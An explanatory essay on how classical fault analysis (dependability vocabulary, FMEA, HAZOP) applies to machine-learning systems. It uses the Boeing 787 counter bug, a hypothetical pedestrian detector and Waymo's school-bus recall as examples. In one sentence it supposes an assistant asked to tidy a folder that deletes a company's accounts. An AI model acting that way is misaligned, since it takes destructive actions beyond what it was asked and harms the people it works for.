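# What counts as a fault in a machine-learning system

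## Fault, error and failure, and the two classical analyses

Fault analysis is the part of engineering that deals with what counts as a system going wrong, what caused it, and what else might go wrong later. Engineers have practised it for decades on aircraft, chemical plants and computers, and they have a fairly settled vocabulary and a few standard procedures. Machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from training on examples rather than from instructions somebody wrote, fit both less neatly. To see where they fit poorly, readers first need the classical picture.

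### From fault to failure

A widely used vocabulary comes from research on dependability, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system to do its job. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set it out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define a system's function as what people intend it to do. The specification describes that function, and the service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. This can happen even when a system meets its specification, if the specification describes the function badly. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

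The wording of that last definition makes a fault someone's judgment about where the trouble began. By contrast, users can often witness a failure, and an engineer can in principle read an error out of a computer's memory.

A fault may sit in a system for years and do nothing. Avizienis and colleagues call it dormant until some input or condition makes it produce an error, and active from then on. The error can then propagate, as the program computes further wrong values from the first one, until a wrong value reaches the users and the service fails. Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite the bad value before using it, or a redundant part may make up for it. The chain also repeats from level to level, because the failure of a component is a fault for the larger system that contains it.

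An ordinary program bug shows all of this. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an order in the Federal Register about a software counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units, which manage the plane's electrical generators. After 248 days of continuous power the counter overflows, meaning that it runs past the largest number it can hold. The FAA does not give the counter's format, but 248 days is consistent with a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ ÷ 100 seconds, or about 248.6 days.

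The fault here is a counter too small for the time it may have to count, with no adequate provision for overflow. It lies dormant from installation and becomes active once the unit has run for 248 days without a power-down. The error is the wrong value in the counter. It propagates inside the unit until the unit goes into failsafe mode, which is a failure of that unit and a fault for the aircraft's electrical system. If the crew or mechanics powered up all four main units at the same time, all four go into failsafe mode together, and the aircraft loses all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA judged that this could lead to loss of control. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing.

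The two remedies acted on different links of the chain. In 2015 the FAA told operators to switch the aircraft's electrical power off at least every 120 days, which resets the count before it can overflow but doesn't remove the fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software in all six control units of each aircraft. This removed the fault, so operators could stop the periodic power-downs once it was installed. When a restart makes a problem go away, an analyst has learned something about the error but may still know nothing about its cause.

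The same bug illustrates the difference between random and systematic faults. A random fault comes from wear or physical chance, as when a contact corrodes or radiation flips a bit in memory. Nobody can predict when it will occur in a given part, but engineers can measure its rate over many parts and use that rate in calculations. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the design, software or manufacturing process. Every copy of the product has the fault and fails in the same way under the same conditions.

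Duplicating parts works well against random faults. If one unit has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a flight, and four units fail independently, the chance that all four fail is (1/1,000)⁴, or one in a trillion. The 787's control units were not independent with respect to the counter, because they all ran the same software. Avizienis and colleagues write that identical channels suit physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, but give no protection against a development fault that recurs whenever its conditions recur. They say that protecting against such a fault requires channels with separate designs. The same argument applies to trained models, because two copies of one model share every weakness.

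Avizienis and colleagues also classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell list the values in their slides *Dependability and its Threats*. The 787 counter is easy to classify from most of these viewpoints.

| Viewpoint | Possible values | The 787 counter |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | development, operational | development |
| System boundaries | internal, external | internal |
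| Phenomenological cause | natural, human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware, software | software |
| Objective | malicious, non-malicious | non-malicious |
| Intent | deliberate, non-deliberate | probably non-deliberate |
| Capability | accidental, incompetence | unknown |
| Persistence | permanent, transient | permanent |

A deliberate fault can be non-malicious, as when a developer knowingly picks a small counter to save memory without foreseeing the consequences. It may take a board of inquiry or a court to decide whether a mistake was an accident or a sign of incompetence.

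Eight two-way choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Many make no sense (a cosmic ray has no intent), and the 2004 paper lists 31 as likely but says that others may be found. The 31 fall into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults that affect hardware, and interaction faults that come from outside during use.

### How a learned system comes about

Someone looking for the 787 fault can find the lines of source code that define and increment the counter. A learned system has no such lines for its behaviour, because of how developers make these systems.

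They first gather data, for instance street photographs on which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. They choose a model, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose a loss, a formula that measures how far the model's output lies from the wanted answer. Where no single answer is right, they may use a reward instead, a score for how good an output is. During the training run a program passes examples through the model and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, so that the loss falls or the reward rises. With a loss ℓ, a model f with weights w, and n examples xᵢ with wanted answers yᵢ, the program is looking for weights that make the average loss small:

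L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

After training, the developers usually freeze the weights, test the model on examples it was not trained on, and deploy it inside ordinary software that supplies its inputs and acts on its outputs.

The training program does not have to contain anything about what a pedestrian looks like. Much the same code, run on other data, would produce a detector of cats or of cracks in concrete. The finished model's output for a given photograph depends on millions or billions of weights that no person chose. An engineer can print out every weight, and researchers can sometimes connect a group of weights with a recognisable pattern, but the printout contains no readable rule such as "a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian".

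Two such systems, both invented, will serve as examples. One is a pedestrian detector in a small driverless delivery vehicle. A camera photographs the road ahead, and a trained network turns each picture into a list of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Ordinary code applies the brakes when a box with a high enough score lies in the vehicle's path. The other is a general-purpose assistant built around a large language model, a network that developers train to continue text from an enormous body of writing and then train further with rewards for useful answers. A harness, the ordinary code around the model, builds its prompts, reads its output and runs tools such as a web search or a mail program. Unlike the detector, which has one job, the assistant may be drafting a letter for one user while it repairs a spreadsheet for another.

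The chain from fault to failure applies to the delivery vehicle at more than one level. If the detector returns no box for a child on a crossing, the detector has failed. Its failure causes an error in the vehicle, a list without the child in it, but the vehicle may still stop in time if it also carries a radar that triggers the brakes. Machine-learning researchers use "error" for any wrong output, as in "error rate", whereas in the vocabulary of Avizienis and colleagues a wrong output is a failure of the model and, at most, an error in the system around it. The fault is harder to identify here than in the case of the undersized counter. The candidates include the photographs, the boxes that people drew on them, the loss and the threshold for braking, and choosing between them requires an argument.

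### Failure mode and effects analysis

The chain is most useful after something has gone wrong. To anticipate problems, engineers use two standard procedures.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works outward from the parts of a system. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to *FMEA*, a guide from ASQ, an American society of quality professionals. The current international standard, published in Britain as BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes and human action. A failure mode is the way a failure occurs. The example below shows the core of the analysis for the cable that connects the delivery vehicle's camera to its computer.

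1. A team from several disciplines sets the boundaries of the study and divides the system into elements. The cable is one element.
2. The team states the function of each element, if possible as a verb and a noun, and how well the element must perform it. The cable must carry pictures, say thirty a second.
3. For each function the team lists failure modes. The cable may carry no pictures, or carry them intermittently.
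4. The team notes how anyone would detect each mode and which safeguards already exist.
5. It traces the effects, first locally and then for the whole system. No pictures reach the detector, and the vehicle drives on without detecting anybody.
6. It looks for causes. Vibration may have worked the plug loose.
7. It ranks the failure modes and decides what to do about the worst.

ASQ calls listing the failure modes the most important activity. Its guide advises the team to rewrite a function in more detail where necessary, so that each failure mode describes a loss of that function. The quality of the table therefore depends on how well the team can state what each part is for.

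For the ranking, many teams calculate a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

S stands for the severity of the effect, O for how often the failure is expected to occur and D for detection. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article in a health-services journal, lists the same multiplication among the steps of an FMEA, usually with 10-point scales, which give a result between 1 and 1,000. Newcomers often read the detection score backwards. It measures what EBSCO, a reference publisher, calls the "unlikelihood of early detection", so a high score means that the failure is hard to catch.

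In a made-up example, a team gives the dead cable a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 4, for an RPN of 120. A self-test that reveals a dead cable before the vehicle sets off could lower the detection score to 1 and the RPN to 30. In an example from ASQ, a manufacturer that packaged tablets found four failure modes with RPNs above 125 and took action until every RPN was below 125. The RPN has known weaknesses, and Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* reports that a 2019 handbook for the car industry replaced it with a lookup table.

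An FMEA table has a row for each way each part can fail, which makes it easy to fill in and check but also makes it easy to miss failures that several parts share. For a single 787 control unit, the row "goes into failsafe mode" would list the loss of one generator out of several as its effect. An analyst would find the loss of all of them only by asking what the units have in common. The 2018 standard partly addresses this with a sample report on parts that may fail from a common cause.

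### Hazard and operability study

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts start from what the designers intended and look for ways the system might depart from it. The British chemical company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, and the first guide followed in 1977, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). Engineers first used HAZOP on chemical plants, and others have since applied it to software, railways, medical devices and administrative procedures.

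The definitions come from *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A "part" is the section of the system under immediate study. Process engineers usually call it a node, and Primatech, a process-engineering consultancy, gives lines and vessels as examples. Each part has a design intent, the range of behaviour that the designer wants or has specified for it. The team describes the intent through properties such as flow, temperature or the data that pass through. Process engineers call these properties parameters, according to Primatech's comparison of the standard's two editions. A guide word is a short prompt that expresses one type of deviation from the intent.

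The example is a node whose intent is to pump cooling water containing an anti-rust additive from a tank to a reactor at a set rate, after an operator has closed a drain. The guide words come from the IEC, and the deviations are illustrative.

| Guide word | Meaning | Deviation at the cooling line |
|---|---|---|
| No | complete negation of the intent | no water flows |
| More | quantitative increase | too much water flows |
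| Less | quantitative decrease | too little water flows |
| As well as | something in addition | oil arrives with the water |
| Part of | only some of the intent | water arrives without the additive |
| Reverse | logical opposite | water runs back into the tank |
| Other than | complete substitution | another liquid arrives |
| Early | relative to clock time | pumping starts ahead of schedule |
| Late | relative to clock time | pumping starts behind schedule |
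| Before | relative to order or sequence | pumping starts while the drain is still open |
| After | relative to order or sequence | the operator closes the drain only once pumping has started |

BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the standard's first edition, divides a study into four stages. First, the organisers define the scope and choose a team, usually of four to seven people. Second, they prepare the documents and the schedule. Third, the team carries out the examination under a trained leader who should not be closely involved in the design. The team takes one node at a time, states its intent and combines each guide word with each property. For every deviation that seems credible, the members look for causes and consequences, note the existing protection and agree on any action. The fourth stage is recording the results and following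 up, which includes checking that the agreed actions were carried out.

The 2001 edition also contrasts HAZOP with FMEA. An FMEA works in one direction, from the failure of a component to its consequences for the system. A HAZOP starts with a deviation and works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. The two combine well. If a HAZOP shows that much depends on one pump, an FMEA of that pump can follow.

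HAZOP might have caught the 787 counter early. Applying the guide word "more" to the duration of continuous power would lead a team to ask what happens if the aircraft stays on for a very long time. But the team would first have to think of duration as a property, and the guide words are less help with that, since they prompt a team to vary properties it has already listed.

### What both analyses assume

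Both procedures need a stated function for every part. In an FMEA, a failure mode is the loss of a function, so a part without a stated function has no failure modes to list. In a HAZOP, the design intent is the baseline for every deviation. IEC treats verifying that intent as outside the study, though the study leader should make sure it is accurate enough to proceed. IEC also acknowledges that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions. For a water pump, engineers can fill this gap from experience.

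The second assumption is that a team can divide the system into parts and examine them one at a time. HAZOP teams divide a system into nodes whose intent they can adequately define, and they examine only what appears on the drawings or other descriptions of the design. Serious hazards sometimes arise from an interaction between several nodes. For those, BSI refers readers to other methods, such as fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. The delivery vehicle divides well into camera, cable, detector, braking code and brakes, but dividing the detector further isn't useful, because nobody wrote down a separate design intent for each layer of its network.

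Finally, people must be able to finish the list of deviations. IEC asks for properties that cover all aspects of the intent and guide words that cover all possible deviations. Even in conventional engineering, a finished list may miss hazards, and its length can be a problem. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applied the method to a robot that helps frail patients to stand up. Applying six guide words to that single task's nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient", gave 54 possible deviations. Guiochet warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts go into too much detail. Still, a team can work through 54 deviations in a few meetings. For the general-purpose assistant, which accepts any text and may return any text or use any of its tools, the team would first have to agree on the properties of a good answer.

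## Deciding whether a behaviour is a failure

A failure is a departure from correct service, so calling a behaviour a failure requires some idea of what correct service would have been. This was easy with the 787, because nobody thinks an airliner should lose its alternating current in flight. People often disagree about whether a learned system has failed, in many cases because they judge the same behaviour against different references. Suppose the detector in the delivery vehicle overlooks a man crouching beside a parked car to tie his shoe. The man will probably think the detector failed, but the developers may point out that it finds as many pedestrians as the contract requires, or more than a human driver would notice.

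### What to judge the behaviour against

A written specification is the obvious reference. People agree on it in advance, two testers who apply it should reach the same verdict, and a contract can refer to it. It suits the vehicle's braking code, where a tester can check a requirement such as "brake within 50 milliseconds of receiving a box with a score above 0.6". It suits the detector less well, because "return a box for every pedestrian" leaves open whether a child in a pram counts, or somebody pushing a bicycle. The specification's writers can add clauses for such cases, but only for those that one of them has thought of.

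An analyst can also judge the behaviour by the system's intended function instead of by the document. The vehicle is meant to deliver parcels without hitting anybody, so by that standard the crouching man matters whether or not a clause covers him. But people's intentions differ and are easy to revise afterwards. The developer may have had quiet suburbs in mind, while the buyer was thinking of a street with a school.

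When a component will sometimes be wrong, the requirement can apply to many outputs together, for instance at most one missed pedestrian in 1,000. This fits the classical vocabulary, in which Avizienis and colleagues want a dependability specification to state how frequent and severe failures may be in a given environment. An error rate is easy to measure and to compare between suppliers. But it covers only the kinds of street and people in the test, and it limits the number of misses regardless of who is missed.

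When nobody can justify an absolute number, it may be enough to compare the system with a human doing the same job. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to a statement by its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Such a figure helps show whether a city is better off with the taxis, but it doesn't settle whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable, since human drivers often drive unacceptably too. The other common comparison is with the previous version of the system. A team can run both versions on the same inputs and look at every case that got worse, which is an easy way to catch a bad update. This can't reveal weaknesses that both versions share, and two detectors trained on largely the same photographs will probably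 share many.

The last possibility is to judge the event after it has happened, as a court or a regulator does. The judges can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing a specification. But they also know the outcome, which tends to make a bad one look more predictable than it was, and their verdict comes too late to protect anyone who was hurt.

### When the specification is at fault

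Avizienis and colleagues judge a service by its intended function. If a service meets its specification but does not perform that function, they attribute the failure to a fault in the specification. The fault may be an omission or an error, such as a misinterpretation, an unwarranted assumption or a typing mistake. Because people may recognise the event as a failure only from its consequences, Avizienis and colleagues conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

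If the delivery vehicle's requirements define a pedestrian as "a person walking, running or standing", and the developers label their photographs accordingly, the finished detector may overlook a woman in a wheelchair. It would meet the requirements, but on the account of Avizienis and colleagues it would still have failed, and the fault would lie in the definition. Standards for road vehicles use the term "functional insufficiency", which covers hazards from incomplete specifications of this kind.

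Bergstra (2012), in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, takes the stricter view that a program fault can't exist without a specification. He defines a failure as a mismatch between what a program does and what its specification requires, and says people tend to forget that "fault" is short for "fault relative to a specification". If the specification differs from what people intended, the specification has a defect, and the program may have none. Bergstra borrows the term "phantom" for an apparent program error that should be fixed by changing the requirements, and he advises against trying to repair the program in such cases.

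Bergstra also describes what happens when people judge a program without its specification. Before 2000, many programs stored years in a form that would not work after the change of century. Their designers, decades earlier, had not intended them to last that long. But after years of use, users had come to expect the programs to keep running, and people judged them faulty against these "spontaneously generated" expectations. Bergstra thinks this was unfair to the designers and owners. Users of a general-purpose assistant form expectations in a similar way. After getting forty correct sums from it, a user will call a wrong answer to the next one a failure, even though no developer promised correct arithmetic. Some developers publish descriptions of how their assistants should behave, but these can't list every task.

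The two positions disagree less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. In the wheelchair case, Bergstra would agree that the software as a whole is defective, since he counts the specification as part of the software, but he would deny that the defect is in the detector. On his view, the detector becomes faulty once the company corrects its definition of a pedestrian, even though its weights have not changed. Bergstra accepts this consequence, writing that a faultless program may become faulty if requirements can change during use.

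He modelled programs as short sequences of simple instructions, and warned that his results may not apply even to ordinary programs, let alone to trained ones. His rule still seems useful for assigning blame, because an analyst who calls a model faulty must name the requirement it broke. But as a test for failures, it would exclude too much. Few learned systems have a specification that covers most of what they do, and under the strict rule a harmful output that the specification doesn't cover would not count as a failure.

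### One wrong output

Machine-learning engineers rarely treat a single misclassification as a failure. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) write in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* that a mismatch between expected and actual output indicates a fault in traditional software, but that a classifier getting one case wrong "does not necessarily indicate a fault".

There are decent reasons for the convention. Some inputs don't contain enough information for a correct answer, such as an image in which a distant pedestrian takes up six pixels. Even the best models make some mistakes on new examples, and developers who see a score of 100% usually suspect that the model has memorised its training data. An isolated mistake is also hard to repair. An engineer who corrects a line of code can often tell what else the correction will affect, but further training on one photograph changes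 weights that the model uses for all the others, so it may cause a mistake on another.

However, the convention conflates two things that Avizienis and colleagues distinguish. A service failure is a single event. A dependability failure occurs when a system has service failures more often, or more severely, than is acceptable. When the detector misses the man tying his shoe, that is a service failure. Whether it is also a dependability failure depends on the limit set for the detector. The convention is sound if it means that one miss doesn't prove the detector misses people more often than allowed, but not if it means that nothing failed.

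Judging a system by its average behaviour also works badly when a single failure is severe enough. Avizienis and colleagues tie the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity, and for catastrophic failures that probability may be so low that one occurrence in a short trial is good evidence that the system exceeds it. If an assistant was asked to tidy a folder and deleted a company's accounts, few people would accept its average behaviour as a defence.

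Another reason for caution is that one miss may be a sample of many. If the weights are frozen, the same picture will give the same or nearly the same result in every vehicle that uses the model. The analyst can find out how far the weakness extends by changing the man's clothes, his distance, the light or the car he is behind. If the detector finds him in nearly all the variants, the original miss was probably a borderline case. If it misses him in most of them, the detector generally fails to detect crouching people. Checking an assistant this way takes more work because developers usually let it choose its words partly at random, so the analyst has to repeat each variant of a request several times.

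### Bug or feature

A 1996 argument about software bugs by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum bears on the same convention. She described how talk of bugs lets people avoid responsibility. Programmers call bugs inevitable in any substantial system, and the public comes to accept them in exchange for an impressive technology. People can then say that nobody could have prevented a bug, so nobody has to answer for the harm it caused. Nissenbaum rejected this excuse and listed it among the barriers to accountability in a computerised society.

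She returned to the subject in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), written with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues. They observe that the line between inevitable and avoidable bugs moves. Better debugging tools make a mistake that once seemed unavoidable look negligent. Learned systems have moved the line the other way. In 1996, they write, calling an error a bug may have been an obvious ploy. Today a developer can more fairly say that some errors belong to the method, because it is statistical, and many experts would call misclassification and randomness features of machine learning. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) similarly contrasts machine learning, which relies on randomness, with the law, where people treat unpredictability as a bug and have ways to seek redress for it.

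Cooper and colleagues argue that such errors, whatever people call them, make it hard to establish causes and blame, just as bugs did. They don't conclude that the errors excuse anyone. Their example is a hypothetical skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs about that well in use, its developers can describe every missed cancer as expected. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even though the cause may be negligence or a change in the patients it sees. In either case, a patient whose cancer was missed gets no explanation.

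The developers' defence is incomplete, though. An accuracy of 94% implies that about six cases in a hundred will be wrong, but not that any particular error was unavoidable. If the system fails mostly on dark skin because the training photographs showed mostly light skin, the developers could have collected more photographs of dark skin. Calling the errors statistical doesn't explain this pattern. To learn whether a given error was avoidable, somebody has to examine how the errors are distributed.

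### Error rates and who bears the errors

A hypothetical test of the pedestrian detector shows how much this matters. The contract permits the detector to miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The developers test it on 20,000 pedestrians, so it may miss up to 20. It misses 18 and passes. An engineer then sorts the results by group.

| Group | Pedestrians in the test | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
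| Wheelchair users | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 19,600 | 6 | 0.03% |
| All | 20,000 | 18 | 0.09% |

The detector misses wheelchair users about a hundred times as often as other people. If the requirement applies to pedestrians as a whole, the detector has passed. If it applies to each group, the detector has failed badly, because the permitted rate implies 0.4 expected misses among 400 people and a chance below one in a trillion of 12 or more. The same detector passes or fails depending on whether the people who wrote the requirement included the words "in each group", a choice they may not have noticed making. Judged against the intended function, a requirement for pedestrians as a whole contains a specification fault by omission, since the buyers presumably wanted the vehicle to be safe for wheelchair users too.

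Cooper and colleagues point out that a higher error rate for wheelchair users puts all of them at extra risk, but any resulting harm falls on one person. It is then unclear whether the developers are accountable to that person or to all wheelchair users.

Chance complicates any verdict that rests on a rate. Suppose that the detector's true miss rate, over all the pedestrians it could ever meet, is exactly the permitted 1 in 1,000. A test on 20,000 of them will not always give 20 misses. If the pedestrians are independent of one another, the number of misses X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing 31 or more is

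P(X ≥ 31) = Σ C(20,000, k) · 0.001ᵏ · 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.013,

where the sum runs over k from 31 to 20,000 and C(20,000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pedestrians the detector misses. A detector exactly at the limit would do this badly only about 1.3% of the time, so 31 misses are fairly strong evidence that the true rate is too high.

The 18 misses are much weaker evidence that the true miss rate is low enough. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 18 or fewer about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate a quarter above the limit would do so about 9% of the time. If the buyer wants a detector exactly at the limit to have less than a 5% chance of passing, the pass mark has to be 12 misses. By the same 5% standard, the buyer can't show that the detector exceeds the limit unless it misses at least 29. A count from 13 to 28 is inconclusive. A contract that says only "at most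 1 in 1,000" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the count in the test or to the true rate, or who should bear the uncertainty. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the pedestrians as independent. Twenty pictures of one woman crossing one street are not independent, and a test full of such repeats is less informative than its size suggests.

Setting requirements for each group makes the sampling problem worse. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 1 wheelchair user in 1,000, the developers would need to test it on about 3,000 wheelchair users with no misses. For rarer groups they may never find enough people. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups are each exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to fail. Somebody also has to choose the groups,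 and a list that includes wheelchair users may still leave out people crouching to tie their shoes. These problems are reasons to choose the groups by how much harm a miss would do, and to write them into the requirement before the test. They don't justify using a single overall figure, which would have hidden a 3% miss rate.

### The school-bus recall

A recall in late 2025 shows how a company and a regulator decided whether a real system's behaviour was a failure. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and must remain stopped. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo after media reports. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes the problem as "traffic safety violations". The agency's December letter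 to the company, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), likewise concerns the system's ability to follow school bus laws. NHTSA therefore judged the behaviour against a written rule, though Waymo had not written it.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for the driving software of 3,067 vehicles, all of which it lists as having the defect (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The company describes the defect as a behaviour. In certain circumstances, a vehicle that was stopped or stopping for a school bus would move off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm.

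According to Waymo, the software already had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes computed that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo doesn't say whether the new method was a trained model or ordinary code. It put its explanation in the box for the defect and left the box headed "Description of the cause" blank.

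Several of the possible references appear in Waymo's chronology. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed school buses, a comparison with the system's own past. They had a correction in every vehicle by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The company gives no figure for human drivers and doesn't explain how the board weighed the comparison. In the statement that Axios carried, Peña cited the company's safety record but admitted that its behaviour "should be better". Waymo did not treat a good average against human drivers as an excuse for repeatedly breaking a specific rule.

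NHTSA's own guidance puts more weight on causes. In a bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) held that a software defect exists when the engineering or root cause of the hazard is known (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2016). Waymo's later filings nevertheless also describe what the vehicle does. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that the vehicle may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) comes closer to a cause, attributing driving through freeway construction zones at speed to wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports two more recalls in November 2026, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

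When a defect is described as a behaviour, anyone can check whether it has gone away. On 12 January 2026, after the correction, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading pupils. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the car had been the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the car's behaviour was not unusual for the traffic around it, but it violated Texas law.

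In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. NHTSA is investigating whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

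## Deciding which part is at fault

Waymo could describe its school-bus defect as a behaviour without giving its cause, but the engineers who correct a system need to know what to change. There are usually several possible causes, as there were for the detector that overlooked a child on a crossing. Developers of an assistant may also disagree about whether the model or its harness is at fault. Which cause an analyst may call the fault depends partly on what the word means, and researchers define it differently.

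### Two definitions

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, uses "bug" to cover faults, defects and similar terms. It defines a bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones, which may concern privacy or robustness as well as correct answers. The item may be the data, the learning program (the code developers write to build and check a model) or the framework (a software library of ready-made training routines).

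Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, use a narrower definition for deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. They say a fault occurs when the component behaves inadequately for its task and the root cause is a human error in developing or training the model. They exclude faults in frameworks from their study. Avizienis and colleagues would call the inadequate behaviour a failure, and would use "fault" only for something that led to it.

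The definitions agree on most everyday mistakes. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a question on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, about a model that predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The developer had ended the network with a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. This was both an imperfection in the learning program and a human error.

The definitions disagree when nobody made a mistake. Suppose a disk develops a defect shortly before the pedestrian detector's training run and silently damages some of the files that record where the pedestrians are. The trained detector then misses people at dusk. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the damaged files are a bug because they are an imperfection in the data that caused the misses. Under Jahangirova and colleagues' definition, there is no fault because a disk defect is not a human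 error. Requiring a human error would exclude very little if every omitted check counted as one, including the developers' failure to check these files, because after a failure it is nearly always possible to name a check that somebody omitted.

The broader definition is more useful for repairing the detector, since the developers have to restore the files whoever is to blame. The narrower one suits an inquiry into responsibility or a study of developers' mistakes. Neither definition gives the analyst a method for finding the fault. Every large data set has imperfections, and it is hard to show that a particular one caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues point out that low accuracy is typically a combined effect of the data, the learning program and sometimes the framework, and that errors may grow or cancel out on the way to the output.

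### Relative correctness

For ordinary software, *What is a fault?* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more formal definition than the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) explains the idea, which goes back to a 2014 paper. Under this definition, a part of a program, or a set of parts, is a fault if some replacement for it would make the program strictly more correct. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the program into parts.

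"Strictly more correct" has an exact meaning. The competence domain of a program is the set of inputs, among those the specification covers, that it handles correctly. If C(p) is the competence domain of the old program and C(p′) that of the new one, the new program is strictly more correct when

C(p) ⊂ C(p′),

that is, when it handles every input that the old one handled correctly and at least one more. Fixing a thousand inputs does not make up for breaking one.

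In their main example, a program should add up items 1 to N of a numbered list, but it adds up items 0 to N − 1. With N = 2 and the list 4, 1, 5, it returns 5 instead of 6. With the list 5, 1, 5, it returns the right answer, 6, by luck. The program's competence domain is the set of lists in which item 0 equals item N.

A programmer can repair the program by moving both the start and the end of the loop up by one. Moving only the start does not help, because the program would then return 1 for the list 5, 1, 5, which it used to get right. So the start of the loop is not a fault on its own, but the start and end together are. The programmer could instead keep the start and end as they are and make each step read the next item along. The statement that reads the items is therefore also a fault, so the program has two faults under the definition, though most people would see one mistake. After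 either repair, the other part is no longer a fault, and making both repairs would break the program again.

An analyst can apply this definition without knowing who wrote the program or why, and can use it to identify partial progress. Diallo and colleagues damaged a program that writes numbers as differences of two squares by changing it in three places. They then tried 48 small changes to the damaged program. None made it fully correct, but two made it strictly more correct in their tests. They recovered the original in three steps by continuing from one of these two.

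Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, connect the idea with reliability, the probability that a program handles a randomly drawn input correctly. A more correct program is at least as reliable, however often each input occurs, but a more reliable program is not necessarily more correct. For example, one of their specifications asks for a number between the square and the cube of the input. A program that always returns 0 is right only for the input 0, and one that always returns 1 is right only for the input 1. If users mostly enter 1, the second program is more reliable, but neither is more correct than the other.

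### Relative correctness and trained models

Accuracy on a test set estimates reliability, so a model can become much more accurate without becoming strictly more correct. Diallo and colleagues wrote about ordinary programs, and the implications of their definition for trained models come from analysis, not experiments.

Suppose the developers of the detector that missed 18 of 20,000 pedestrians, 12 of them wheelchair users, add photographs of wheelchair users and retrain it. The new detector misses only nine people, but the old one found three of those nine. Neither detector's competence domain contains the other's, so this replacement does not show that the old data were a fault. A different set of photographs might do better, but the same problem will probably occur with each set the developers try. Training on new pictures also changes how the detector classifies old ones, especially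 those close to the border between "person" and "no person". Even a second training run on the same data usually corrects a few of these errors and introduces others. Under the definition, there may therefore be no fault in the data, loss or settings.

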